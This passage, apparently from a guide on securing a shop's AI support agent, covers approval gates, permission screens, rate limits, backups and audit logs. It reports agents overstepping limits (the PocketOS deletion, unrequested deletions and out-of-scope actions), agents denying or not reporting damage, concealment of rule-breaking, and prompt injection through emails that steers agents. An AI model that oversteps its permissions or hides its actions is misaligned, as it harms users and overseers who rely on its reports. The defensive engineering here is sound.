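- Run the action if staff can reverse it within minutes and it changes only one customer's records.
- Hold it if it changes several customers' records, even if a backup could restore them.
- Hold it if staff can't reverse it or its effect leaves the organisation, unless fixed code already limits the damage.
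- Refuse it if the agent never needs to do it.

Anthropic grades harm by its programming agent in a similar way. On the ten-point scale in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also classifies actions by how sensitive their data is. That matters for reads, which the shop's column grants and row policies already restrict.

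The rule gives these results for eight of the agent's possible actions:

| Action | Can staff reverse it? | Records changed | Does the effect leave the shop? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current customer's order | Nothing to reverse | None | No | Run |
| Mark one order as delivered | Yes | 1 | No | Run |
| Refund £35 for the order the customer named | Rarely | 2 | Yes | Run, because `refund_order` fixes the amount |
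| Refund £240 | Rarely | 2 | Yes | Hold |
| Send the "refund issued" template | No | None | Yes | Run, because code fixes the recipient and wording |
| Send a free-text reply to a complaint | No | None | Yes | Hold |
| Cancel all 60 open orders for a discontinued vase | Partly | 60 | Yes, once customers hear | Hold |
| Drop the refunds table | Only from a backup | All | No | Refuse |

The £240 refund needs a separate function because `refund_order` only allows refunds up to £100. If four of the day's 40 writes and 15 of its 200 emails need approval, staff get 19 requests a day instead of the 240 they would get if every action needed it.

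### How a sound gate works

Grigorev's review didn't save the DataTalks.Club database, because the proposal he read didn't show what `terraform destroy` would delete. A gate should show the approver what the action will do, and then make sure that the system does exactly that:

1. The harness holds the call and tells the model that it is waiting for a decision.
2. The harness computes a preview from the database, such as the number of rows the call would change, a sample of them and the total amount of money.
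3. The approver sees the preview, the exact statement with its values, and the customer's original email.
4. The approver logs in to a page that the agent has no tool to reach, and approves or refuses.
5. The harness stores the approval with an expiry time, a limit of one use and a hash of the call. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing even one character produces a different hash.
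6. Just before acting, the credential broker or mail gateway hashes the call it has received. It goes ahead only if the hash matches an approval that is unexpired and unused.

If nobody answers in time, the harness refuses the call and passes the ticket to a colleague.

The approver shouldn't rely on the model's own summary, because a hostile email can make the model write a reassuring one. The hash has to cover everything that determines the action's effect, including the values, the database name and any attachment. Hashing only the command `terraform destroy` would have produced the same hash for either state file.

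Approval has failed in real agent products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories from three products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the system actually did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro also tested whether five models would notice such a change. When nothing signalled it, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked it up. The service that carries out the action should therefore check for changes at the moment it acts.

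### Trial runs inside a transaction

For changes to rows, the most accurate preview comes from running the statement and then undoing it. A transaction is a group of statements whose changes stay provisional until a COMMIT makes them permanent. A ROLLBACK discards them. The harness could preview the cancelled vases like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE shop.orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE item = 'blue vase' AND status = 'open'
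RETURNING order_id, customer_id, price;  -- list the changed rows
ROLLBACK;
```

The approver sees 60 orders. If the model had left out `status = 'open'`, the list would also include orders for vases that customers received years ago, and the approver might notice the mistake from the list's length alone.

New orders may arrive between the preview and the approval, so the broker can run the approved statement in a second transaction, compare the changed rows with the approved list, and commit only if they match.

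The scripted tests showed that MySQL commits before it drops a table, so a trial run of DROP TABLE would permanently delete the table. For such statements, the harness can instead count the table's rows with a SELECT or test the change on a restored copy. PostgreSQL can roll back the drop, but the trial locks the table until it ends, so the shop's website has to wait to use it.

Rolling back a trial run also can't recall an email that a trigger has sent. The harness must accept only one statement at a time, because a COMMIT hidden in the model's SQL would make the trial's changes permanent. A hidden COMMIT defeated the read-only connector described earlier in much the same way.

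An email can't have a trial run, so the gateway should hold the finished message and show it to the approver exactly as the customer would receive it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system called Cordon, which reduced irreversible mistakes by holding outgoing actions in a staging area for checking.

### One approval, two payments

A single-use approval can still lead to two payments. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a user's permission to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. The system rejects the used token but issues a new one because the retry looks like a new request, and another $500 leaves the account.

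To measure how often agents ask again, the researchers gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome unclear. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Something had already gone wrong in every run, so repeats should be much rarer in ordinary work.

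Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state causes the same problem. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent crash just after a payment and restored it to a point just before. It paid again in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. The test bank rejected repeated reference numbers, but the model wrote a new number each time.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let someone reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. A dishonest employee could let the agent delete it, restore the agent to the moment after the approval, and have it delete another customer's data instead. This worked in both of the researchers' attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature, and failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guarantees that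 an action runs exactly once.

The remedy is to count how often the system has acted on the person's decision, however many tokens it has issued for it. The count must sit outside the prompt, in a store that the agent can't change and that a restore doesn't rewind. The broker could use up an approval like this:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET uses_left = uses_left - 1
WHERE approval_id = 812
  AND call_hash = '9f2c41d7'     -- shortened here
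  AND expires_at > now()
  AND uses_left > 0;
```

The broker goes ahead if the statement changes one row and refuses if it changes none. For a database write, this statement and the write should share one transaction, so that both happen or neither does. If two copies of the agent try to use the approval at once, the second has to wait and then finds no uses left. A repeated request for the same decision must return approval 812 instead of creating a new one.

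An email or a bank transfer can't share a transaction with the shop's database. The broker therefore sends an idempotency key, a reference that stays the same on every retry, and the receiving service skips any request whose key it has already processed. The approval number can serve as the key, but the model must never choose it. When Xu and colleagues combined stored counts with such keys, 12,000 simulated crashes and restarts produced no duplicates. They note that the counts alone can't prevent a duplicate if the receiving service doesn't check the key. In that case, somebody has to check whether the first attempt worked before trying again.

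`refund_order` already rejects a second refund for the same order, but no such check stops a duplicate goodwill payment that isn't tied to an order's status.

### How carefully do people review requests?

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

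A better test of approval is whether people catch a bad request. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

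The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people guarding their own data. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, the catch rate is so low that it is hard to treat frequent routine prompts as a serious safeguard.

The decline over a session fits older research. People tend to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. Hospital staff who hear many alarms that need no action respond more slowly to the ones that do, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

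### What the approver needs to see

Even an attentive approver can't judge a request if the evidence isn't in it. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note in a supplier's file makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted, and the file name looks ordinary.

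The researchers tested four versions of the approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Everyone judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
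| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of the combined effect may have helped further, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests both with and without the statement.

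Half of the requests in this test were unsafe, which must have kept people alert. An approver at the shop might see one bad request a month, so these catch rates are probably optimistic.

The statement is useful only if ordinary code writes it from recorded events. For a held reply, the shop's harness could write, "This message goes to customer 318. Before writing it, the agent read a support note that mentions customer 402." The approver should be able to open the note. A wrong statement could mislead people more than having no statement, and Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether reviewers notice errors in these statements.

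At about 33 seconds each, the shop's 19 requests would take ten or eleven minutes a day.

People also approve actions that they understand but nobody asked for. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Most let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm, but about a third also let it permanently delete an old timesheet or read private messages. The shop's approvers need written grounds for refusal, such as "the customer didn't ask for this", because an unrequested action can look helpful.

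### Fewer requests, batches and second approvers

The usual advice is to ask for approval less often and about things that matter. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this, since users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it.

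Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. For a second group of Yan's participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for the participants to decide. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than participants who reviewed all 18 actions.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. It isn't clear why this group approved more, but asking people to write rules didn't make them firmer. The shop should decide which actions the agent may never take, rather than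 leave that to whoever is on duty.

Batch review puts similar requests side by side. A manager could look at the morning's large refunds in one table, where five refunds to the same address would stand out more than they would one at a time. But customers wait longer, and an "approve all" button would undo the benefit. None of the experiments above tested batch review.

A second approver helps most when both people are already attentive. If two people each catch 13.6% of bad requests independently, about 75% still get through. If each approves 24.2% of bad requests, as in Hossain and colleagues' best version, only about 6% get through. Real approvers are less independent, because the second may assume that the first has checked. The shop should hide the first decision from the second person, and require two approvers only for rare and serious actions, such as emailing every customer about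 a product recall.

Staff could also measure their own attention by occasionally planting a request that an approver ought to refuse, with the execution step switched off.

### Letting a model screen the requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's survey of five commercial agents, which often made users choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions that they had little view into. Many vendors now favour automated decisions. Claude Code, for example, has an "auto mode" in which a model reviews actions in the user's place. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this has been the default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

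Anthropic's earlier article explains how the screening works. Fixed rules let through actions such as reading files. A fast filter checks the rest and flags doubtful actions for a slower check that uses reasoning. The screening model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This keeps the agent's arguments and the text of a hostile web page from influencing it directly.

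In the version described there, the screen wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the user's request as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

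The later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the model missed, so using both checks would have added little. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so the screen may not explain the whole difference.

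Independent tests produced much worse figures. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 128 routine operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The permission checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex.

The two sets of results differ largely because they involved different kinds of actions. Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands. Yang and colleagues used requests that deliberately left the limits unstated, such as one to delete old files without saying whose. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. A careful person might also have missed many of these, or might have asked for clarification.

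The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the screens judge the same actions again:

| Product | Bad actions approved, before | After | Good actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped far more than using a stronger model, which brought no consistent improvement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But a screen can still approve actions it identifies as outside the limits. In one run, Codex's screen rated the user's authorisation as low for 30 medium-risk actions but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

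The shop's harness already has the limits for each ticket, so it can write the sentence itself: "Customer 318 only; order 5127 only; no refund above £100." The screen also needs information about who owns an order. In a separate comparison across several models, Yang and colleagues found that once the limits were explicit, adding the tools' output reduced missed actions from 9% to 2%. At the shop, however, that output may contain hostile text. To avoid this, the harness can pass on only fixed fields, such as the order's number, owner and price.

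The shop gets only 19 requests a day, so it can let the screen refuse or hold calls without letting it approve any. A company with thousands of requests a day may have to let a model release the routine ones, and should then expect errors like those above. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

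## How do rate limits, delays and backups contain a failure?

Some harmful actions will get past all the checks described so far, because an approver misses one or nobody wrote a rule for it. The shop can still limit how many happen, give staff time to notice them, and undo part of the damage. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, says rate limits reduce the number of harmful actions in a given time but don't prevent them. The lower rate gives staff a better chance of noticing before the damage is serious.

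### The token bucket

Network engineers use a token bucket to limit how fast a sender puts data on a line, and the same method works for emails or refunds. (These tokens are only counters, unrelated to API tokens or the word fragments that a model reads.) The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*. Each action takes one token. An action that finds the bucket empty has to wait, and, as the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains, tokens that arrive at a full bucket overflow and are lost. An agent that has been idle can therefore act *b* times at once, and after that only as fast as the bucket refills. In a time *t*, the number of actions is at most

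*b* + *rt*

A rate limiter with a capacity of 10 emails and a refill rate of 20 an hour lets a hijacked agent send at most 10 + 20 × ¼ = 15 emails in 15 minutes.

The total keeps growing until somebody notices. If the hijack starts at 6 pm and staff find it at 9 the next morning, the same bucket allows 310 emails. Lowering the refill to 2 an hour overnight cuts that to 40.

The mail gateway can keep the bucket in a database table that the agent can't reach:

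```sql
-- Take one email token (capacity 10, refill 20 an hour)
UPDATE buckets
SET tokens = least(10, tokens + 20 * hours_since(refilled_at)) - 1,
    refilled_at = now()
WHERE bucket = 'email'
  AND least(10, tokens + 20 * hours_since(refilled_at)) >= 1;
```

`hours_since` is a small function the shop writes. As with the `approvals` table, a single statement checks and reduces the count, and the gateway holds the email if no row changes. Scrimba's *Token bucket*, a programming lesson, mentions a counter with a limit of 100 that let 400 simultaneous requests through, because requests could read the count before earlier ones had updated it.

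### A limit that normal work rarely reaches

The shop's agent sends about 200 emails a day. Spread over 24 hours, that is about eight an hour, well below the refill rate of 20 an hour. But if customers write mainly during an eight-hour working day, the agent needs to send 25 an hour. The bucket would allow only 170 emails by closing time, leaving 30 customers waiting each day.

The shop can choose the numbers better by running the past three months of sending times through buckets of different sizes and counting the days on which an email would have had to wait. If the busiest ordinary hour had 35 emails, a capacity of 20 and a refill of 40 an hour would seldom delay anything, but a hijacked agent could send 30 emails instead of 15 in 15 minutes. The shop has to decide whether 15 more bad emails are worse than some late replies.

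Emails over the limit should wait in a queue rather than fail, because the mail may double during a courier strike and those customers still need answers. When the shop plans something unusual, such as a product recall, a manager can raise the limit in advance for a day.

### Counting more than calls

A limit on tool calls counts an UPDATE that changes one order the same as one that changes a million. An email with fifty Bcc recipients also counts as one message. The shop therefore needs caps on the size of each action's effect as well as on the number of actions. These figures are examples:

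| Cap | Enforced by | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rows changed per statement | Credential broker | A long series of small statements |
| £1,500 in refunds per day | `refund_order` | Smaller thefts repeated over many days |
| 60 distinct recipients per hour | Mail gateway | Repeated messages to one customer |
| 5 seconds per query | Database and harness | Hundreds of short queries |
| £30 of model use per day | Harness | Harm that takes only one call |

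The support agent can't exceed the row cap, because `refund_order` changes one order at a time. The cap is for agents with wider write access. The broker runs their statement inside a transaction and commits only if the number of changed rows PostgreSQL reports is within the cap. If the shop has set up its tables so that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders, PostgreSQL reports only one deleted row. DROP and TRUNCATE report no row count, so the agent's database role must not have permission to run them.

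If there were no refund cap, the agent could pay out 40 refunds of just under £100 in a day, nearly £4,000 in total, without breaking a rule. A token bucket can enforce the cap if each refund removes one token per pound.

PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* explains that the `statement_timeout` setting is off by default and applies to each statement separately, so a hundred four-second queries would all pass a five-second limit. `transaction_timeout` ends any session that stays in one transaction too long, but it doesn't limit the total query time if the agent runs each query in its own transaction. The harness should therefore add up the query time for each customer email and stop running queries when the total reaches a set limit.

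A cap on model spending mostly protects the shop from a large bill. It stops an agent from retrying a failed call all night, or a stranger from running up costs with enormous emails. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security firm's summary of the newer list, recommends a hard spending cap and limits on loops and on how many further tasks an agent can start. These limits would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which needed only one request.

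### An automatic stop

An email that exceeds the hourly rate can wait, but a day's refunds reaching £1,500 by noon suggests that something is wrong. At that point the shop can withdraw the agent's ability to write:

1. A monitoring program adds a row to a table called `stops`.
2. The broker checks that table before it creates any temporary write login, and refuses while a stop is open.
3. The broker closes any refund connections already in use and deletes their logins.
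4. The gateway stops sending free-text replies and saves them as drafts.
5. The monitor alerts a named member of staff.

The agent can still read orders and prepare answers, so customers get slower service instead of none.

The monitor's own login should be able to add rows to `stops` but not change or delete them. A faulty or hijacked monitor can then halt refunds, which is a nuisance, but can't restart them. Only two or three named people should be able to close a stop, after looking at the refunds that caused it. The agent should have no tool for closing one. The stop should not end automatically at midnight, because a thief could then take £1,500 every day.

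An automatic stop gives strangers a way to disrupt the shop. Someone could send enough plausible refund requests to reach the cap and block refunds for everyone else. A lower cap for each customer helps, because it stops that customer's refunds long before the shop reaches its overall cap. If someone controls many accounts, the lower cap doesn't help, and the shop may have to process refunds by hand that day.

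### Holding mail and deletions

An outbox holds each message for a fixed time before the gateway sends it. Unlike a confirmation gate, it releases the message without anyone's approval. Support customers won't notice a ten-minute delay, but it may prevent less harm than the shop expects.

Suppose a hijacked agent uses the first bucket above, with a capacity of 10 and a refill of 20 an hour, and someone notices after 15 minutes. By then the agent has requested 15 emails. The 11 it requested in the first five minutes have already gone out, so staff can stop only the other four.

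The outbox works much better if the gateway stops releasing mail as soon as the bucket is empty. An agent that sends as fast as it can will empty the bucket within seconds, while all ten emails are still in the outbox, so none of them leave. A busy morning can also empty the bucket, so staff need a page where they can review the held messages and release them quickly. An attacker who sends one email every five minutes never empties the bucket, and only someone reading the emails would notice that attack.

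For records, the equivalent is soft deletion. The database marks a row as deleted and hides it, and a nightly job removes rows marked more than 30 days ago. The job should have its own login, and the database should set the date of the mark. If the agent could set the date, it could backdate the mark by a year, and the job would remove the row that night. Soft deletion doesn't protect a row that the agent overwrites. Data that a customer has asked the shop to erase also stays for another month, unless the shop makes an exception.

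The PocketOS agent could delete its volume immediately because Railway's 48-hour delay covered deletions in the dashboard but not through the API. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had always relied on API calls taking effect immediately. He describes Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow while keeping recoverable ones fast. API deletions now wait 48 hours too, and Railway also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

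### A delay that nobody watches

A 48-hour delay would probably have been enough for PocketOS, because a missing production database is hard to overlook. But if an agent deleted last year's order archive on a Friday evening, the delay might end on Sunday before anyone complained.

In 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost its entire private cloud. According to Google Cloud, its own staff had left one field blank when they set up the system a year earlier, and the software filled in a fixed one-year term that nobody knew about. The system deleted the cloud when the term ended, and it sent UniSuper no warning because UniSuper hadn't requested the deletion.

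*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts a delay on deleting backups only if the deletion request also triggers an alert that will arrive even when the organisation's own systems are compromised. At the shop, an alert sent to the support address would go first to the agent, so a text message from an outside monitoring service to the person on duty is safer.

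The delay should also be longer than the longest period when nobody is looking. If the shop's staff leave at 6 pm on Friday and return at 9 am on Monday, nobody is looking for 63 hours, so a 48-hour delay would need somebody on call at the weekend.

### What a backup must satisfy

The read replica described earlier copies a mistaken DELETE within seconds, so it doesn't count as a backup. A backup has to meet several conditions to stay usable after an agent's mistake.

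The backup needs a different identity from the agent's, so that no credential the agent holds or could find can delete it. NCSC suggests refusing destructive requests from every customer account, including administrators and backup programs, and agreeing any exception through a separate channel, such as a phone call. The encryption key needs the same protection, since an encrypted backup is useless without it. NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed period rather than a fixed number of them. If the shop keeps only the latest seven, a faulty agent that triggers seven backups after damaging the data will replace every good copy.

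A backup also needs to be stored separately from the original data. UniSuper's cloud covered two geographic regions, but iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reports that the deletion affected both. UniSuper said that backups with another provider had reduced the loss. Keeping a copy in a second region protects against a fire, but one account may still control both copies.

Finally, it should allow point-in-time recovery, the method used for the PostgreSQL backup in the scripted tests. An administrator restores a full copy of the database, then replays an archived log of later changes up to a chosen moment. If that moment turns out to be wrong, the administrator can try another, because the database keeps the history after each recovery separate from the original, as PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains.

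PostgreSQL archives the log in files that are normally 16 megabytes, and it archives each file only when it is complete. A small shop might not fill one on a quiet night, and a disk failure would then destroy several hours of changes that hadn't reached the archive. The `archive_timeout` setting forces a new file at a fixed interval, and a minute or so is reasonable according to the manual. The archive also contains practically all the data in the database, including card details, and row policies don't apply to it, so the shop has to restrict who can read it as well as who can delete it.

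### Data lost and time to restore

A backup works well if it limits both data loss and recovery time. The data lost is everything written since the latest copy that the company can restore. The recovery time runs from the decision to recover until the database is usable again. Companies usually set a target for each, called the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective.

Suppose an engineer's agent with broad database permissions marks every order as cancelled at 3 pm, and staff notice at 4:30. The last full backup was made at 2 am. If the shop has only that backup, it loses the 13 hours of changes made before the mistake. If it also has an archived log of those changes, it can restore the orders as they were at 2:59 pm.

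However, PostgreSQL can restore only the whole server, not one table, so putting the restored copy into service would erase the orders customers placed between 3 pm and 4:30. The shop should instead restore to a second server and copy the old statuses back into the live database. Someone has to check the few orders whose status legitimately changed after 3 pm.

The time needed depends mostly on size:

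- copying a 200 GB backup at 100 MB a second takes about 33 minutes;
- replaying 26 GB of log at 100 GB an hour takes about 16 minutes;
- checking the result and copying the statuses back might take another 40 minutes.

The orders would be correct again at about 6 pm.

The software-hosting company GitLab shortened this process with a delayed replica, a second server that applies every change eight hours late. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes how a user deleted a label and its links to many issues. Engineers paused the replica before it reached the deletion, replayed the log to just before that point, and copied the label back. The replay took 50 minutes and the whole repair took 90. Fetching the full two-terabyte backup would have taken about five hours before any replay could begin. AWS offers delayed replicas for its hosted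 PostgreSQL. A delayed replica helps only if someone notices the mistake within the delay, so it doesn't replace a separate backup.

### Practising the restore

On 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer who was repairing a replica deleted the database directory on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but about 300 GB had gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) goes through the recovery methods the company thought it had:

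- The daily backups didn't exist. The backup program was for an older version of PostgreSQL and had been stopping with an error.
- The program reported its failures by email, but the receiving mail server rejected those messages.
- Nobody had switched on disk snapshots for the database servers, because the other methods seemed sufficient.
- Engineers had already wiped the replica as part of the repair.

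Only a snapshot remained, which an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for a test. GitLab lost the changes made since then, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Copying the data back from slow test disks took around 18 hours. The company found that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them.

The first trial restore would have revealed that the backup store was empty. GitLab now automatically restores each of its application databases to a new server every day, as it stood at a chosen moment, and runs queries to check the data. Every quarter, staff also rehearse a disaster and measure how much data is lost and how long recovery takes. On a smaller scale, the shop could automatically restore its backup every week, count the orders and compare the newest one with the live database. Twice a year, someone who didn't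 set up the backup should restore it by following the written instructions.

### What a restore leaves undone

A restored database no longer matches the world outside it. If the shop put the 2:59 pm copy into service, a refund paid at 3:20 would vanish from the refunds table, although the customer has the money. `refund_order` could then refund the same order again. The `approvals` table would also revert, which would make used approvals valid again. Before the shop turns the agent's write access back on, staff need to compare the refunds table with the payment company's records and cancel every outstanding approval. New records can also reuse numbers that customers have already received in emails. GitLab avoided this by raising all its ID counters by 100,000 after the restore.

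Restoring a backup can't recall a delivered email or bring back a refund. The shop can send a correction, ask the customer to return the money, or ask the payment company to reverse the transfer, but each depends on somebody else. Once customer data has reached a stranger, the shop can't recover it in any useful sense, because deleting or restoring its own copy doesn't affect the stranger's. The shop can only warn the affected customers, and the caps on rows and recipients largely determine how many it has to warn.

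## What should the audit log record, and who should be able to change it?

Before the shop can warn customers about a leak, someone has to find out whose data went where. The database shows only how the records look now, but an audit log shows how they got that way, provided it has the right fields and nobody has altered it.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 5127 and later complains that the shop refunded order 5172 instead. An investigator needs the log to show when this happened, what the agent requested and what the database did. To find out why no layer stopped it, the investigator also needs to know which rule applied, who approved the call and what text the model had read. An investigation of a leaked message also requires the exact message and its full list of recipients.

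A complete record of the refund might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "record": 20417,
  "time": "2026-11-12T10:42:07Z",
  "written_by": "credential broker",
  "environment": "production",
  "ticket": 9064,
  "agent": {"name": "support agent", "model": "model-7",
            "prompt_version": 31},
  "database_login": "refund_c09e",
  "customer": 318,
  "call": {"function": "refund_order", "order_id": 5172},
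  "policy": {"rules_version": 14, "decision": "hold",
             "reason": "order not named in email"},
  "approval": {"id": 845, "approver": "staff-12",
               "shown_at": "2026-11-12T10:42:01Z",
               "approved_at": "2026-11-12T10:42:05Z"},
  "result": {"status": "committed", "refunded": "64.00 GBP"},
  "sources": [
    {"email": 77120, "sha256": "c41e...", "from": "ticket inbox"},
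    {"support_note": 2291, "sha256": "08ba...",
     "from": "read_records, call 2"}
  ],
  "previous_hash": "5d20...",
  "hash": "e8b3..."
}
```

The customer wrote "the blue vase" instead of an order number, so the policy check held the refund. An approver released it after four seconds, barely enough time to open the email. The agent had also read support note 2291, and if that note mentions order 5172, it probably explains the mix-up. If the log left out the approval times and the sources the agent read, the investigator would see only a valid, approved refund.

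Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use a similar set of fields. They record the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, because the two can differ. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because logging it raises privacy concerns and some model providers may forbid it.

Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for the policy decision behind a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search on the policy field returned only that entry. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, so real investigations will be messier.

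The `from` entries identify the tool call that returned each piece of text. This matters because an attacker can write a false source into the text itself, such as "copied from the manager's instructions". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) found that one planted line made a simple source check miss 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each source to the lookup that produced it prevented this without adding false alarms.

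### Who should write the log

The agent should not write its own log. Some agents in the trials by Kaya and colleagues failed to report damage or denied it, and an attacker can send an email instructing an agent to leave something out. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft design for auditing agents online, has each service record the request it received, whatever the agent reports. An agent's own account may help with debugging, but it is weak evidence for an outsider.

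At the shop, the harness can record what the model read, what it proposed and how the policy check responded. The credential broker, part of the same trusted code, records the approved call. Neither can record what a thief does after logging in directly with a stolen password, but the database can. PostgreSQL can log every statement it receives, and ordinary users can't turn that off. The mail gateway records the envelope and the finished message.

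A malicious email connector shows why mail records need to be independent. In 2025, someone published `postmark-mcp`, a package that imitated a connector for the email service Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that found the problem, the package worked properly for 15 versions before one added line began copying every email to an outsider. The connector sent the copies by Bcc, so a harness that logged the agent's tool calls would have listed only the intended recipients. Postmark's *Security Alert* told users to check their email logs, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advised looking there for Bcc traffic to the attacker's domain.

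A nightly job can compare the shop's logs and report any disagreement:

| What the job finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A refund in the database that the broker didn't record | Someone used a stolen or borrowed login |
| A refund in the broker's log but not in the database | The write failed, or someone restored an older copy |
| An email in the gateway's log that the harness didn't record | Another program has access to the gateway |
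| A recipient in the mail provider's log that the gateway didn't record | Someone has tampered with the gateway or stolen its credential |

The broker should write one record before it acts and another afterwards. If it saved its only record in the same transaction as the refund, a rollback would erase the evidence of the attempt. If the second record is missing, something crashed partway, and staff need to check whether the money moved. The broker should refuse to act if it can't write the first record, because otherwise an attacker could fill the log's disk and then work unrecorded. The drawback is that refunds stop whenever the log is down.

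All these programs should send their records to a small log service on a separate server. Their credentials should let them add records but not change or delete any. The engineers who maintain the agent shouldn't administer that server, since they may be the people under investigation.

The log needs protection from tampering, however often it is checked. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can break a rule and try to hide it. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage more thorough concealment of the rest. The result is theoretical and applies equally to a dishonest employee.

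### How a hash chain reveals an edit

Someone always administers the log server, so the shop also needs a way to detect changes. A hash chain links each record to the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the text of record *i*, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The log stores *h*ᵢ with record *i*. Each hash depends on the previous one, and therefore on every earlier record.

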